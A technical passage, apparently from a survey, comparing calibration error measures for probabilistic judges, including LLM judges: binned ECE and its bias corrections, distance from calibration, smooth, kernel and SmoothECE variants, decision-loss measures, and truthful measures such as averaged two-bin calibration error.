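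The first term on the right is the squared gap the evaluator wants to measure, and the second is bias. After weighting by the bin's share $n_m/n$, each bin adds $q_m(1-q_m)/n$ to the score, so the total bias grows in proportion to the number of bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* derives the exact bias for a calibrated judge whose reports are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and grouped into $M$ equal-width bins. When empty bins are rare, this bias is almost exactly $M/(6n)$. With ten bins and 1,000 cases, it is 0.0017, or 0.041 after taking the square root.

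The evaluator does not know $q_m$, but $\bar{y}_m(1-\bar{y}_m)/(n_m-1)$ is an unbiased estimate of the second term. Subtracting it in every bin gives the corrected squared error:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\left[(\bar{y}_m-\bar{p}_m)^2-\frac{\bar{y}_m(1-\bar{y}_m)}{n_m-1}\right].$$

Every bin needs at least two cases. When reports vary within a bin, the correction is only approximate.

For the judge with 100 verdicts at 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55, the squared error was 0.011. The correction subtracts about 0.0065 and leaves 0.0045, so the square root falls from 0.105 to 0.067. More than half of the original squared error may have been noise. The corrected value can also be negative, and for a calibrated judge it often will be, because the estimate varies around an average of zero.

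Meteorologists introduced this correction. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with it, the number of cases needed to estimate the squared error to within 50% grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than roughly in proportion to the number of bins. The uncorrected biases are all positive, so they add up, while the errors that remain after the correction can have either sign and partly cancel. On CIFAR-10 with 100 bins, the corrected estimates were much closer to the value for the full evaluation set, but the results with ten bins were mixed. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) builds on the same correction to give confidence intervals that are valid for large samples.

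Roelofs and colleagues compared the correction with the monotonic sweep, both with equal-mass bins. On the simulated image classifiers, the sweep had the smaller average bias, 0.35 percentage points against 0.50. The correction did better for perfectly calibrated classifiers, because the best number of bins was four or fewer and the sweep used too many. Neither method measures errors that cancel out within a bin.

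The absolute version has no equally simple formula. Kumar and colleagues suggest simulating new frequencies around the observed ones, measuring how much this raises ECE, and subtracting the increase. They present this as a heuristic that worked well in their experiments, but for a perfectly calibrated judge it removes only about 41% of the bias under the normal approximation, because the simulation starts from gaps that noise has already widened. An expected score of 0.040 would fall to about 0.023.

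### A reference value from simulated outcomes

Another option is to leave ECE as it is and find out what a calibrated judge would have scored with the same reports:

1. Keep the judge's reports and the bins fixed.
2. For each case with report $p$, draw an artificial outcome that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise.
3. Compute ECE from the artificial outcomes.
4. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times.

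The average of the simulated scores is the reference value. The share of simulated scores at least as high as the observed one is a p-value, which estimates how often a calibrated judge would score at least that badly by chance. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of resampling to assess observed calibration errors. Applying it to each bin separately produces the consistency bands on some reliability diagrams. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an example in which a classifier had a classwise ECE of 0.179, and about 1.6% of 1,000 simulated scores were higher.

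The judge with 100 verdicts had an ECE of 0.08. A calibrated judge with the same reports would average about 0.055 and would score 0.08 or more about 21% of the time, so a score of 0.08 is weak evidence of miscalibration.

But in the same data, the verdicts at 0.90 are fairly strong evidence of overconfidence, even allowing for the three groups checked. Only 30 of those 40 verdicts were correct, and a calibrated judge would do that badly about 0.5% of the time. ECE combines this group with the noise from the other two, so a test based on it can miss an error that affects only some of the reports.

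Subtracting the reference value from the observed ECE overcorrects, giving too low an estimate of the true error. For example, a judge that is off by 0.05 everywhere has an observed ECE of about 0.058 on 1,000 cases. Subtracting the reference value of 0.040 would leave 0.018, about a third of the judge's true error.

### Why no estimator works for every judge

All of these methods correct for noise within a chosen set of bins. No method can estimate the true calibration error itself without assumptions, as *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* proves by adapting a result from the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). Suppose a judge's possible reports include every value in some small interval around $c$. Then for any estimator of the squared true calibration error, and at any sample size, there are populations for which the estimator's bias is at least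 arbitrarily close to

$$\frac{c(1-c)}{2}.$$

At $c = 0.5$ this is 0.125, half the squared error of a judge that reports 0.5 when the true frequency is always 0 or 1.

The proof compares two populations that look the same in any realistic sample. In the first, the judge's reports are all slightly different numbers very close to 0.5, and each outcome is a fair coin flip. The judge is calibrated, so its error is 0. The second population is a fixed list of a billion cases drawn from the first, with their reports and outcomes, and each new case is picked at random from this list. Each report belongs to only one case on the list, so the true frequency at that report is 0 or 1, and the squared error is about 0.25.

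An evaluator with 1,000 cases has only about a 0.05% chance of drawing any entry twice. Without repeats, the data look exactly like coin flips. An estimator must therefore give nearly the same average estimate for both populations, although the true values are 0 and 0.25. The best compromise is 0.125, which is wrong by 0.125 for both. Collecting more data does not help, because for any sample size, the list can be long enough to make repeats rare.

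The result concerns the worst case at each sample size. For a fixed list, a large enough sample would contain many repeats and expose the error. Some estimators, such as rankECE, converge to the right answer for any fixed judge. The result also does not apply to judges that use only a limited set of values, since each value can have its own bin.

The textbook's original theorem is about upper bounds on calibration error, which matter for certifying that a judge is well calibrated. If reports are continuous and a bound must be valid for every population, then with the chosen confidence it is at least as large as the average distance between reports and outcomes. For a calibrated judge whose reports are near 0.5, that distance is about 0.5, so the bound is too high to certify the judge.

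### Bounds under weaker and stronger assumptions

A useful bound requires ruling out calibration curves that jump between 0 and 1 a billion times. Continuity is not enough, since a continuous curve can still oscillate arbitrarily fast. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) gives two sufficient conditions, both for the absolute version of the error.

One assumption is a limit on the curve's total variation, which is the sum of its rises and falls. If the true frequency never decreases as the report rises, the total variation is at most 1. The evaluator fits a step function to part of the data, with a penalty for each rise or fall, and uses the rest to measure the average distance between the reports and the fitted curve. Adding margins for sampling error and errors in the fit gives an upper bound on the calibration error that holds with a chosen probability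 at any sample size. No finite sample can verify the assumption, but Ciosek and colleagues consider it reasonable for classifiers that have learned to give higher scores to likelier cases.

Their preferred method adds a small random perturbation to each of the judge's reports, which avoids assumptions about the original judge. Cases with slightly different original reports can then receive the same new one. The new calibration curve is a weighted average of nearby values of the old curve, which limits its slope to at most $1/(2h)$ if the perturbation has scale $h$. In the example with the list, a report would no longer identify a single entry, and the true frequencies would return to about 0.5.

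With $h = 1/64$, or about 0.016, the slope is at most 32. Perturbations of this size hardly changed AUROC on three classification tasks. But the bound applies only to the perturbed reports, so users must receive those instead of the originals.

Both methods need a lot of data. Ciosek and colleagues report that even the perturbation method needs about ten million cases to bound the error to within 0.01 or 0.02. In theory, halving the margin takes about eight times as much data with this method and sixteen times as much with the limit on total variation.

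They also tested ordinary ECE on four simulated calibration curves. It was very competitive on three of them, but on the fourth its error was large and did not shrink as the sample grew.

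## What do smooth, kernel and distance-based measures fix?

If a judge reports 0.5 for every claim and half the claims are true, its true calibration error is 0. If its reports then move to 0.501 for the true claims and 0.499 for the false ones, the error jumps to 0.499. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) avoids this jump by measuring how far the reports would have to move to become calibrated.

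### Distance from calibration

The distance between two judges $f$ and $g$ is the average absolute difference between their reports on the same cases. The distance from calibration is the distance to the nearest calibrated judge:

$$\mathrm{dCE}(f) = \min_{g\ \text{calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,|f(X) - g(X)|.$$

For the judge that reports 0.499 and 0.501, the nearest calibrated judge reports 0.5 for everything, so the distance is 0.001. (That calibrated judge is useless, so a small distance does not show that the reports are informative.)

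The true calibration error is also a distance, but to the calibrated judge that replaces each report with the true frequency at that report. Here, that judge reports 0 and 1, so the distance is 0.499. The distance from calibration is the smallest distance to any calibrated judge, so it can never exceed the true calibration error.

The distance to calibration sometimes equals the true calibration error. For example, a judge might always report 0.70 when 60% of the claims are true. A calibrated judge's reports average to the base rate, 0.60, so this judge's reports must move by at least 0.10 on average to become calibrated. Its true calibration error is also 0.10.

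### Why evaluators cannot measure the distance directly

The distance depends on the individual cases, while an evaluator usually has only reports and outcomes. Suppose a judge reports 0.55 for half of the cases and 0.45 for the other half, but the true frequencies are the other way round. At least two kinds of population fit this description:

- All cases with the same report are alike. The nearest calibrated judge then reports 0.5 for everything, and the distance is 0.05.
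- 90% of the cases are coin flips and 10% are certain. The judge gives 0.55 to the certainly false cases and 0.45 to the certainly true ones. Exchanging the reports of just these cases makes the judge calibrated. This moves 10% of the reports by 0.10, so the distance is at most 0.01.

The reports and outcomes look the same in both populations, so we can't distinguish the populations with any amount of such data. Błasiok and colleagues therefore define a lower distance $L$ and an upper distance $U$, the smallest and largest distances compatible with the reports and outcomes. They prove that $U$ is at most $4\sqrt{L}$ and that gaps of this order occur.

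*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that, even with access to the cases, computing the distance exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. The number of samples needed to estimate the distance grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible cases.

### Consistent measures

Since the distance itself is out of reach, Błasiok and colleagues ask for a measure that follows it closely enough. They call a measure $\mu$ consistent if there are positive constants $a$, $b$, $c$ and $s$ such that, for every judge and population,

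$$b\,\mathrm{dCE}^{\,s} \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; a\,\mathrm{dCE}^{\,c}.$$

The right side makes $\mu$ small for every judge that is nearly calibrated, and the left side stops it from being small for a judge that is far from calibrated. (Consistency in statistics is a different property, which concerns growing samples.) For any measure that uses only reports and outcomes, $s$ must be at least $2c$ because of the population with the hidden certain cases. Such a measure can therefore determine the distance only up to a square or square root.

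The true calibration error is never smaller than the distance, so it satisfies the left side. It fails the right side because reports of 0.5 ± ε have a distance of ε but an error near 0.5, however small ε is.

Ordinary binned ECE can be too high or too low. With a bin edge at 0.5, it is also near 0.5 for these reports. It can be 0 for a miscalibrated judge, such as the earlier one that reports 0.62 and 0.68 when the true frequencies are 0.42 and 0.88.

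### Smooth calibration error

The residual of a case is the outcome minus the report, $Y - f(X)$. If a judge is calibrated, the residuals average to zero at every report, so any weighted average of them is also zero when the weights depend only on the report. Smooth calibration error is the largest weighted average that an evaluator can obtain with slowly changing weights:

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f) = \sup_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[w(f(X))\,(Y - f(X))\bigr].$$

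The supremum is over all functions $w$ from $[0,1]$ to $[-1,1]$ whose slope is at most 1 in absolute value.

The slope limit prevents the weights from switching sign abruptly. Without it, the evaluator could use +1 wherever the judge is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident, which would give the true calibration error. If the weights had to be constant, the result would be the absolute value of the average residual. Smooth calibration error always lies between these two values.

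For reports of 0.5 ± ε, the residuals are $0.5-\varepsilon$ for the true claims and $-(0.5-\varepsilon)$ for the false ones. Each group is half of the data, so the weighted average is

$$\tfrac12(0.5-\varepsilon)\,\bigl[w(0.5+\varepsilon)-w(0.5-\varepsilon)\bigr] \;\le\; \tfrac12(0.5-\varepsilon)\cdot 2\varepsilon \;\approx\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

The two reports are 2ε apart, so their weights can differ by at most 2ε. With ε = 0.001, smooth calibration error is about 0.0005.

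The same limit keeps the measure small when errors alternate in sign over a short range. The judge that reports 0.62 and 0.68 is off by 0.20 every time, but its smooth calibration error is only 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006. For the earlier judge with 100 verdicts, the weights that maximise the measure are −1 at 0.90 and −0.65 at 0.55. They give 0.047, which is closer to the signed average of 0.04 than to the ECE of 0.08.

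*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) explains how smooth calibration error differs from ECE by comparing two datasets. One contains the real reports and outcomes, and the other has the same reports with outcomes drawn at random from the reported probabilities. The true calibration error equals the total variation distance between the two, which is the share of probability that must move to turn one into the other, regardless of how far it moves. Smooth calibration error is between half the earth mover's distance and the full distance. The earth mover's distance multiplies the probability moved by how far it moves, so shifting a case from 0.501 to 0.499 adds almost nothing to it.

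Kakade and Foster introduced the measure in 2008 under the name "weak calibration". Błasiok and colleagues later proved that it is always between half and twice the lower distance $L$. Computing it on a sample means solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. The unknowns are the weights at the observed reports, and the slope constraint needs checking only between neighbouring reports.

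### Kernel calibration error

Kernel calibration error replaces the search for the best weights with a formula. For $n$ cases with reports $f_i$ and outcomes $y_i$,

$$\mathrm{kCE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(y_i-f_i)(y_j-f_j)\,K(f_i,f_j)}.$$

The kernel $K$ measures how close two reports are. The Laplace kernel, $K(u,v)=e^{-|u-v|}$, is 1 for identical reports and falls as they move apart. A pair of residuals raises the total if their signs match and lowers it if their signs are opposite, with a larger effect when the reports are closer. The measure is still a supremum over weighting functions, and the kernel determines which functions the evaluator may use.

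For the 100 verdicts, the residuals add up to −6 at 0.90, 0 at 0.70 and +2 at 0.55, so the double sum is $36 + 4 - 24e^{-0.35} \approx 23.1$. Dividing by $100^2$ and taking the square root gives 0.048.

Chance raises this measure too. For a calibrated judge, the residuals of different cases are independent with mean zero, so only the terms with $i=j$ contribute to the expected sum. The expected squared error is the average of $p(1-p)$, divided by $n$. For the reports in the 100 verdicts, its square root is 0.041, so an observed value of 0.048 is unremarkable. This measure improves on ECE because its noise does not depend on a number of bins. With 1,000 cases and reports near 0.5, the noise is about 0.016, compared with 0.040 for ECE with ten equal-mass bins.

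The choice of kernel affects consistency as well as scale. Błasiok and colleagues prove that the Laplace kernel gives a consistent measure but that the Gaussian kernel, $e^{-(u-v)^2}$, does not. In some populations, as a parameter ε goes to 0, smooth calibration error shrinks only like a power of ε while the Gaussian version shrinks like $e^{-1/\varepsilon}$. The Gaussian kernel is almost flat near zero, so it treats slightly different reports as identical, and opposite errors cancel. For the judge that reports 0.62 and 0.68, the Laplace version is 0.034 and the Gaussian version is 0.008.

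An exact computation covers all $n^2$ pairs, or 100 million for 10,000 cases. Błasiok and colleagues suggest averaging $10n$ randomly chosen pairs instead. This estimates the square of the calibration error, so it works poorly when the error is small. With 10,000 cases and reports near 0.5, sampling pairs adds a standard error of about 0.0008, which is twice the squared value of 0.0004 for a calibration error of 0.02. The full sum is slow but feasible at that size.

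### Interval calibration error

Interval calibration error keeps the bins but charges for their width. For any division of the range into intervals, the evaluator computes binned ECE and adds the average width of the bins, weighted by how many cases each one holds. The measure is the smallest total over all possible divisions:

$$\mathrm{intCE}(f) = \min_{\text{bins}}\ \bigl(\text{binned ECE} + \text{average bin width}\bigr).$$

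Wide bins allow errors to cancel but add more width to the total. For the judge that reports 0.62 and 0.68, a single bin that just covers both reports has a binned ECE of 0 and a width of 0.06, for a total of 0.06. Two very narrow bins would have a total of about 0.20.

Adding the average bin width as a penalty makes binned ECE an upper bound on the distance from calibration. Replacing each report with the true frequency in its bin always gives a calibrated judge, and it changes the reports on average by at most the binned ECE plus the average width. The bound holds for any set of bins, so evaluators can repair a published ECE by adding the penalty. For example, an ECE of 0.03 with ten equal-width bins shows that the distance is at most 0.13, apart from sampling error. Błasiok and colleagues also recommend shifting all the bin edges together by a random amount, so that the result does not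 depend on whether an edge falls at 0.5.

Searching every division is impractical, so the algorithm tries widths of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, averages over random shifts at each width, and keeps the smallest total. Although consistent, interval calibration error itself can still jump when the reports change slightly.

### SmoothECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, wanted a consistent measure that evaluators could also read from a plot, as they can with binned ECE. Their measure, SmoothECE, replaces bins with overlapping bell curves:

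1. Compute the residual $y_i - f_i$ for every case.
2. Choose a bandwidth $\sigma$ and spread each residual over the range from 0 to 1 with a Gaussian curve $K_\sigma(t, f_i)$ of that width, centred on the report. Any part of the curve that would fall outside the range reflects back into it.
3. Average the spread residuals at each point $t$, take the absolute value, and integrate over the range:

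$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \Bigl|\,\frac1n\sum_i K_\sigma(t,f_i)\,(y_i-f_i)\Bigr|\,dt.$$

4. Find the bandwidth at which the result equals the bandwidth itself, $\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \sigma$. That value is the SmoothECE.

A wider bandwidth lets more opposite residuals cancel, so the integral never rises as $\sigma$ grows. It therefore equals $\sigma$ at exactly one value, which a binary search can find. The evaluator doesn't choose the bandwidth, which removes one opportunity to adjust the score. Like the penalty for bin width, this rule prevents heavy smoothing from producing a low score.

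Smoothing the residuals avoids an error that smoothing the outcomes can introduce. For example, if a calibrated judge always reports 0.5, the smoothed outcome frequency is 0.5 even at nearby points such as 0.45 and 0.55. Comparing that frequency with the diagonal would make the judge appear miscalibrated by about $0.8\sigma$. The judge's residuals average to zero, so smoothing them doesn't create this error.

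A fixed Gaussian kernel fails, but SmoothECE can use a Gaussian because its bandwidth shrinks with the measured error, so closely spaced errors cannot cancel completely. For reports of 0.499 and 0.501, the bandwidth and the resulting SmoothECE value are both about 0.02.

For judges that use only a few values, Błasiok and Nakkiran also consider it reasonable to give each value its own bin instead.

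### How the measures compare

The table shows each measure's value for three judges, assuming unlimited data. The judge that reports 0.499 and 0.501 gives the higher number to the true claims.

| Measure | Reports 0.499 and 0.501 | Reports 0.62 and 0.68 | Always reports 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True calibration error | 0.499 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Distance from calibration | 0.001 | at most 0.03 | 0.10 |
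| Smooth calibration error | 0.0005 | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| Kernel calibration error (Laplace) | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.10 |
| Interval calibration error | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| SmoothECE | 0.020 | 0.068 | 0.10 |

The judge that always reports 0.70 has the lowest true calibration error of the three but scores worst on every other measure. All the measures give it the same score because its error is in only one direction. They diverge when a judge is overconfident at some reported probabilities and underconfident at nearby ones.

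The next table gives the known bounds in terms of the lower distance $L$, and the number of samples needed to estimate each measure to within ε. Sample sizes are given up to constant factors.

| Measure | Bounds | Cases needed | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth calibration error | between $L/2$ and $2L$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | linear program |
| Kernel calibration error (Laplace) | between constant multiples of $L$ and $\sqrt{L}$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | sum over pairs of cases |
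| Interval calibration error | between $U$ and $4\sqrt{L}$ | $1/\varepsilon^3$ (for the practical version) | binning at several widths and shifts |
| SmoothECE | between $L/2$ and $2\sqrt{L}$ | $1/(\sigma\varepsilon^2)$ if its value exceeds $\sigma$ | close to linear time |

These guarantees are loose at realistic error levels. A smooth calibration error of 0.01 is compatible with a distance from calibration anywhere between 0.005 and $4\sqrt{0.02}$, or about 0.57. The bounds show that the measures cannot fail completely, but an evaluator cannot use them to convert one score into another.

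### The case for ECE

The true calibration error has an advantage for people who act on the reports. Suppose an operator accepts or rejects each answer that an LLM judge has graded. The operator's payoff is 1 for accepting a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. An operator who takes the reports at face value accepts every answer with a report above 0.5.

With the judge that reports 0.62 and 0.68, the operator accepts everything and has an average payoff of 0.65. But only 42% of the answers at 0.62 are correct, so rejecting them would raise the average to 0.73. The operator's regret is 0.08, the payoff lost by trusting the reports instead of using the best rule based on them.

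This regret is at most twice the true calibration error, for any set of actions and any payoffs between 0 and 1. Suppose the judge reports $p$ and the true frequency is $q$. The expected payoff of any action changes by at most $|p-q|$ between $p$ and $q$. Someone who relies on $p$ can therefore overrate the action they choose by up to $|p-q|$ and underrate the best action by up to the same amount, so they lose at most $2|p-q|$ in expected payoff. Averaging over all reports gives the bound.

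Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, turn the regret itself into a measure. Calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest regret that taking the reports at face value can cause in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is 0 only for a calibrated judge. Gopalan and Hu give its relation to the true calibration error, written here as ECE:

$$\mathrm{ECE}^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{CDL} \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{ECE}.$$

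Both ends of the range are nearly attainable. If a judge always reports 0.50 and 55% of the answers are correct, an operator who rejects at 0.50 gets a payoff of 0.45 instead of 0.55. The regret is 0.10, twice the calibration error. If the reports are instead spread evenly from 0.05 to 1 and each is 0.05 too high, the calibration error is again 0.05, but CDL is at most about 0.0026. An accept-or-reject decision goes wrong only when the operator's threshold lies between the report and the true frequency, and few cases meet that condition when the reports are spread out. A low ECE therefore guarantees low regret, but regret can also be low when ECE is high.

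Smooth calibration error gives no such guarantee. A judge could report 0.501 for every wrong answer and 0.499 for every correct one, with equally many of each. The operator would then accept every wrong answer and reject every correct one, for a payoff of 0. Reversing both decisions would give 1, so the regret is as large as it can be, yet the smooth calibration error is about 0.0005. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) proves that such cases exist for any positive smooth calibration error.

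They also describe a remedy from earlier work, adding random noise to the reports before acting on them. If the noise is about as large as the square root of the smooth calibration error, the average loss exceeds that of a nearby calibrated judge by at most a constant times that square root. In the example, noise of up to 0.022 in either direction makes the decisions almost random and raises the payoff from 0 to about 0.48. That is close to the payoff of 0.5 from a judge that always reports 0.5, but far below the payoff of 1 from reversing the decisions. The guarantee is weaker because it compares the operator with the users of nearby calibrated judges, not with the best use of the same reports.

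### Measures designed for decisions

CDL has the same problems as the true calibration error, since each is small only when the other is. It jumps when tied reports separate, and no finite sample is enough to estimate it in general. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) describe ECE as actionable, because it limits the harm to decisions, but not testable from data. They describe the distance from calibration as testable but not actionable.

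Their compromise, cutoff calibration error, looks for the range of reports with the largest total residual:

$$\sup_{I}\ \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f(X))\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X)\in I\}\bigr]\bigr|,$$

where $I$ is any interval of reports and $\mathbf{1}$ selects the cases inside it. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Twice this measure limits the regret relative to any rule that converts the reports into new probabilities without changing their order. For the judge that gives wrong answers 0.501, the interval above 0.5 yields about 0.25, so the measure exposes a problem that smooth calibration error almost misses. The corresponding bound on regret is about 0.5, while the operator's full regret is 1, because reversing the decisions changes the order of the reports. The restriction is reasonable for judges that usually give better answers higher reports, but it excludes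 exactly the failure in this example.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether CDL can be estimated depends on which conversion rules are allowed. It can be estimated when the rules preserve order, and also when they cross any threshold only a limited number of times. It cannot be estimated for the family of all rules with slope at most 1, even though the same slope limit makes smooth calibration error easy to estimate. This is because a rule that oscillates very slightly around a decision threshold still reverses the decision at each crossing. The paper also shows that isotonic regression performs nearly as well as the best order-preserving map for all proper losses at once, which supports a common practice of recalibrating once and letting different users apply their own payoffs.

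Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, change the user's behaviour instead. They first prove that if users take reports exactly at face value, no measure can both limit every user's regret and approach zero on growing samples from every calibrated judge. When all the reports in a sample differ, someone with hindsight could choose the right action for each case separately, so even a calibrated judge appears to cause regret. A measure can meet both requirements if users round the reports before acting.

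Rounding gives binned ECE a new justification. If users round each report down to the edge of its bin, their regret is at most twice the average gap between the rounded reports and the true frequencies. If the number of bins is the cube root of the sample size (ten for 1,000 cases), a calibrated judge's score shrinks at least as fast as one over that cube root as the sample grows. But the limit on regret applies only to decision rules that use the rounded report. Reports of 0.62 and 0.68 both become 0.6, so the operator can no longer reject one group and accept the other.

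Bairaktari and colleagues improve on this with Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, which is continuous, limits regret for anyone who responds to the reports in a suitable way, and can be estimated with nearly optimal error. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* similarly claims that rankECE, its estimator without fixed bins, is both testable and actionable.

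## Can a judge lower its calibration error by hiding what it knows?

A judge that always reports the base rate, like DeGroot and Fienberg's rain forecaster, is perfectly calibrated, but its reports contain no information about any particular case.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each, where about half of the answers were correct. One simulated judge reported 0.5 for every answer. Another reported 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every incorrect one. Both had an ECE of 0.00, but the first had an AUROC of 0.50, the value for guessing, while the second had an AUROC of 1.00, the value for perfect ranking.

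Both judges are calibrated, so they should tie on ECE. The usual measures are flawed on a finite sample, where they can give a constant judge a lower calibration error than a well-informed one. A judge can therefore lower its expected score by hiding what it knows.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) began the systematic study of this problem. A calibration measure is truthful if its expected value on a sample is lowest when the judge reports the true probabilities. Truthfulness matters even if nobody intends to deceive, because a developer who tries several prompts for an LLM judge and keeps the one with the lowest ECE may choose the prompt that makes the reports least informative.

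### Honest reports that score worse than a constant

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) give a simple example in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*. Each case has its own true probability, drawn uniformly between 1/3 and 2/3, and the judge knows and reports it. Since the reports are all different, ECE without bins compares each one with a single outcome of 0 or 1. Every gap is then at least 1/3, and the average is about 0.48 no matter how many cases there are.

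A judge that always reports 0.5 puts every case in the same bin. Its calibration error is the distance between 0.5 and the overall frequency. This distance averages about 0.013 on 1,000 cases and shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

Binning narrows the difference but does not remove it. With ten equal-width bins, the honest judge's reports fall into four bins, each with its own chance error. Its expected ECE on 1,000 cases is about 0.025, twice that of the constant judge. Even a judge that always reports 0.52, which is uninformative and miscalibrated, has a slightly lower expected ECE than the honest judge, at about 0.022.

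### Averaging the reports never raises the score

Suppose a judge replaces every report with the average of all its reports. Hartline and colleagues prove that this never raises ECE, binned ECE with fixed bins, smooth calibration error or the lower distance from calibration. This holds for every possible set of outcomes.

After averaging, the only remaining gap is between the average report and the outcome's base rate. On the original reports, none of these measures can be smaller than that gap. Binned ECE cannot be smaller because merging bins never raises it, and merging them all leaves only the gap. Smooth calibration error is always at least the absolute average residual, which equals the gap. The distance is at least as large as the gap because calibrated reports average to the base rate.

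The same reasoning covers SmoothECE and interval calibration error.

The judge with 100 verdicts at 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55 had an average report of 0.75 and a base rate of 0.71. If it had reported 0.75 every time, its ECE would have fallen from 0.08 to 0.04 and its smooth calibration error from 0.047 to 0.04. It could have done this using only its own reports, without the answer key. But its users could no longer have told the confident verdicts from the doubtful ones.

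### Removing the reward for pooling

The squared version of binned ECE shows where the reward comes from. Write $f_i$ for the report on case $i$, $p_i$ for its true probability and $y_i$ for its outcome. For a bin $B$ with $n_B$ cases, the contribution to the squared error is

$$\frac{n_B}{n}\left(\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i\in B}(y_i-f_i)\right)^2=\frac{1}{n\,n_B}\left(\sum_{i\in B}(y_i-f_i)\right)^2.$$

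If the reports are honest and the outcomes independent, the expected value of the squared sum is the total of the variances $p_i(1-p_i)$. Dividing by $n_B$ turns this total into an average, so the bias of the squared error grows with the number of bins. An honest judge that uses four bins has about four times the bias of a constant judge that uses one.

Hartline and colleagues remove the division by bin size. They add up the squared sums of residuals and divide only by $n^2$, which is the same for every judge. For any reports, honest or not, the expected result is

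$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{B}\left(\sum_{i\in B}(p_i-f_i)\right)^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i).$$

The second term depends only on the true probabilities, so the judge's reports can't change it. The first term is never negative, and honest reports make it 0, so they minimise the expected error.

A judge can still influence which cases share a bin, but this no longer helps it. The evaluator may choose the bins based on the reports, or even at random, but not based on the outcomes. This rules out methods like the monotonic sweep, which uses the observed frequencies to set the number of bins.

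With equal-mass bins, the evaluator only has to break ties between equal reports at random to make the squared version of ECE truthful. The bins all have the same size, so dividing by bin size rescales every judge's score equally. Random tie-breaking spreads a constant judge's cases over all the bins, so the judge loses the advantage of pooling them.

Truthfulness alone does not make a measure useful. A measure that gives every judge 0 is truthful, and so is the version with a single bin, which detects only overall overconfidence or underconfidence. Hartline and colleagues therefore also require a measure to be complete and sound. It is complete if a calibrated judge's expected score approaches 0 as the sample grows, and sound if a miscalibrated judge's does not. (The Brier score is truthful but not complete, since a calibrated judge of coin flips scores 0.25 on any amount of data.)

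### Averaged two-bin calibration error

Their main proposal, averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), uses only two bins and a random boundary between them:

1. Draw a boundary $q$ evenly from the range between 0 and 1.
2. Put the reports below $q$ in one bin and the rest in the other.
3. Add up the residuals in each bin, square the two sums, add them and divide by $n^2$.
4. Average the result over all possible boundaries.

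$$\mathrm{ATB}=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{1}{n^2}\left(\Bigl(\sum_{i:\,f_i<q}(y_i-f_i)\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_{i:\,f_i\ge q}(y_i-f_i)\Bigr)^2\right)\right].$$

Suppose a judge reports 0.2 and 0.8 for two claims, and the outcomes are 0 and 1, so the residuals are −0.2 and +0.2. The boundary falls between the two reports with probability 0.6, and the error is then (0.04 + 0.04)/4 = 0.02. Otherwise both claims share a bin, the residuals cancel, and the error is 0. ATB is therefore 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012.

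A judge that reported 0.5 for both claims would score 0 on these outcomes, so honest reporting does not get the better score on every sample. The table covers all four possible pairs of outcomes, assuming 0.2 and 0.8 are the true probabilities and the outcomes are independent.

| Outcomes | Probability | ATB, honest | ATB, always 0.5 | Smooth error, honest | Smooth error, always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
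| 0 and 1 | 0.64 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.16 | 0.202 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.16 | 0.202 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.04 | 0.192 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.208 | 0.160 |

The constant judge's smooth calibration error is never higher, and it is clearly lower in expectation. Under ATB, the constant judge does better when the outcomes differ and worse when they agree, and the two effects exactly offset each other.

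The average over boundaries also has a simple closed form. A random boundary leaves two reports in the same bin with probability $1-|f_i-f_j|$, so

$$\mathrm{ATB}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(y_i-f_i)(y_j-f_j)\,\bigl(1-|f_i-f_j|\bigr).$$

ATB is the square of a kernel calibration error with a triangular kernel. For the 100 verdicts, the residuals add up to −6 at 0.90 and +2 at 0.55, so the ATB is (36 + 4 − 24 × 0.65)/10,000, or 0.0024. A calibrated judge with the same reports would have an average ATB of 0.0017.

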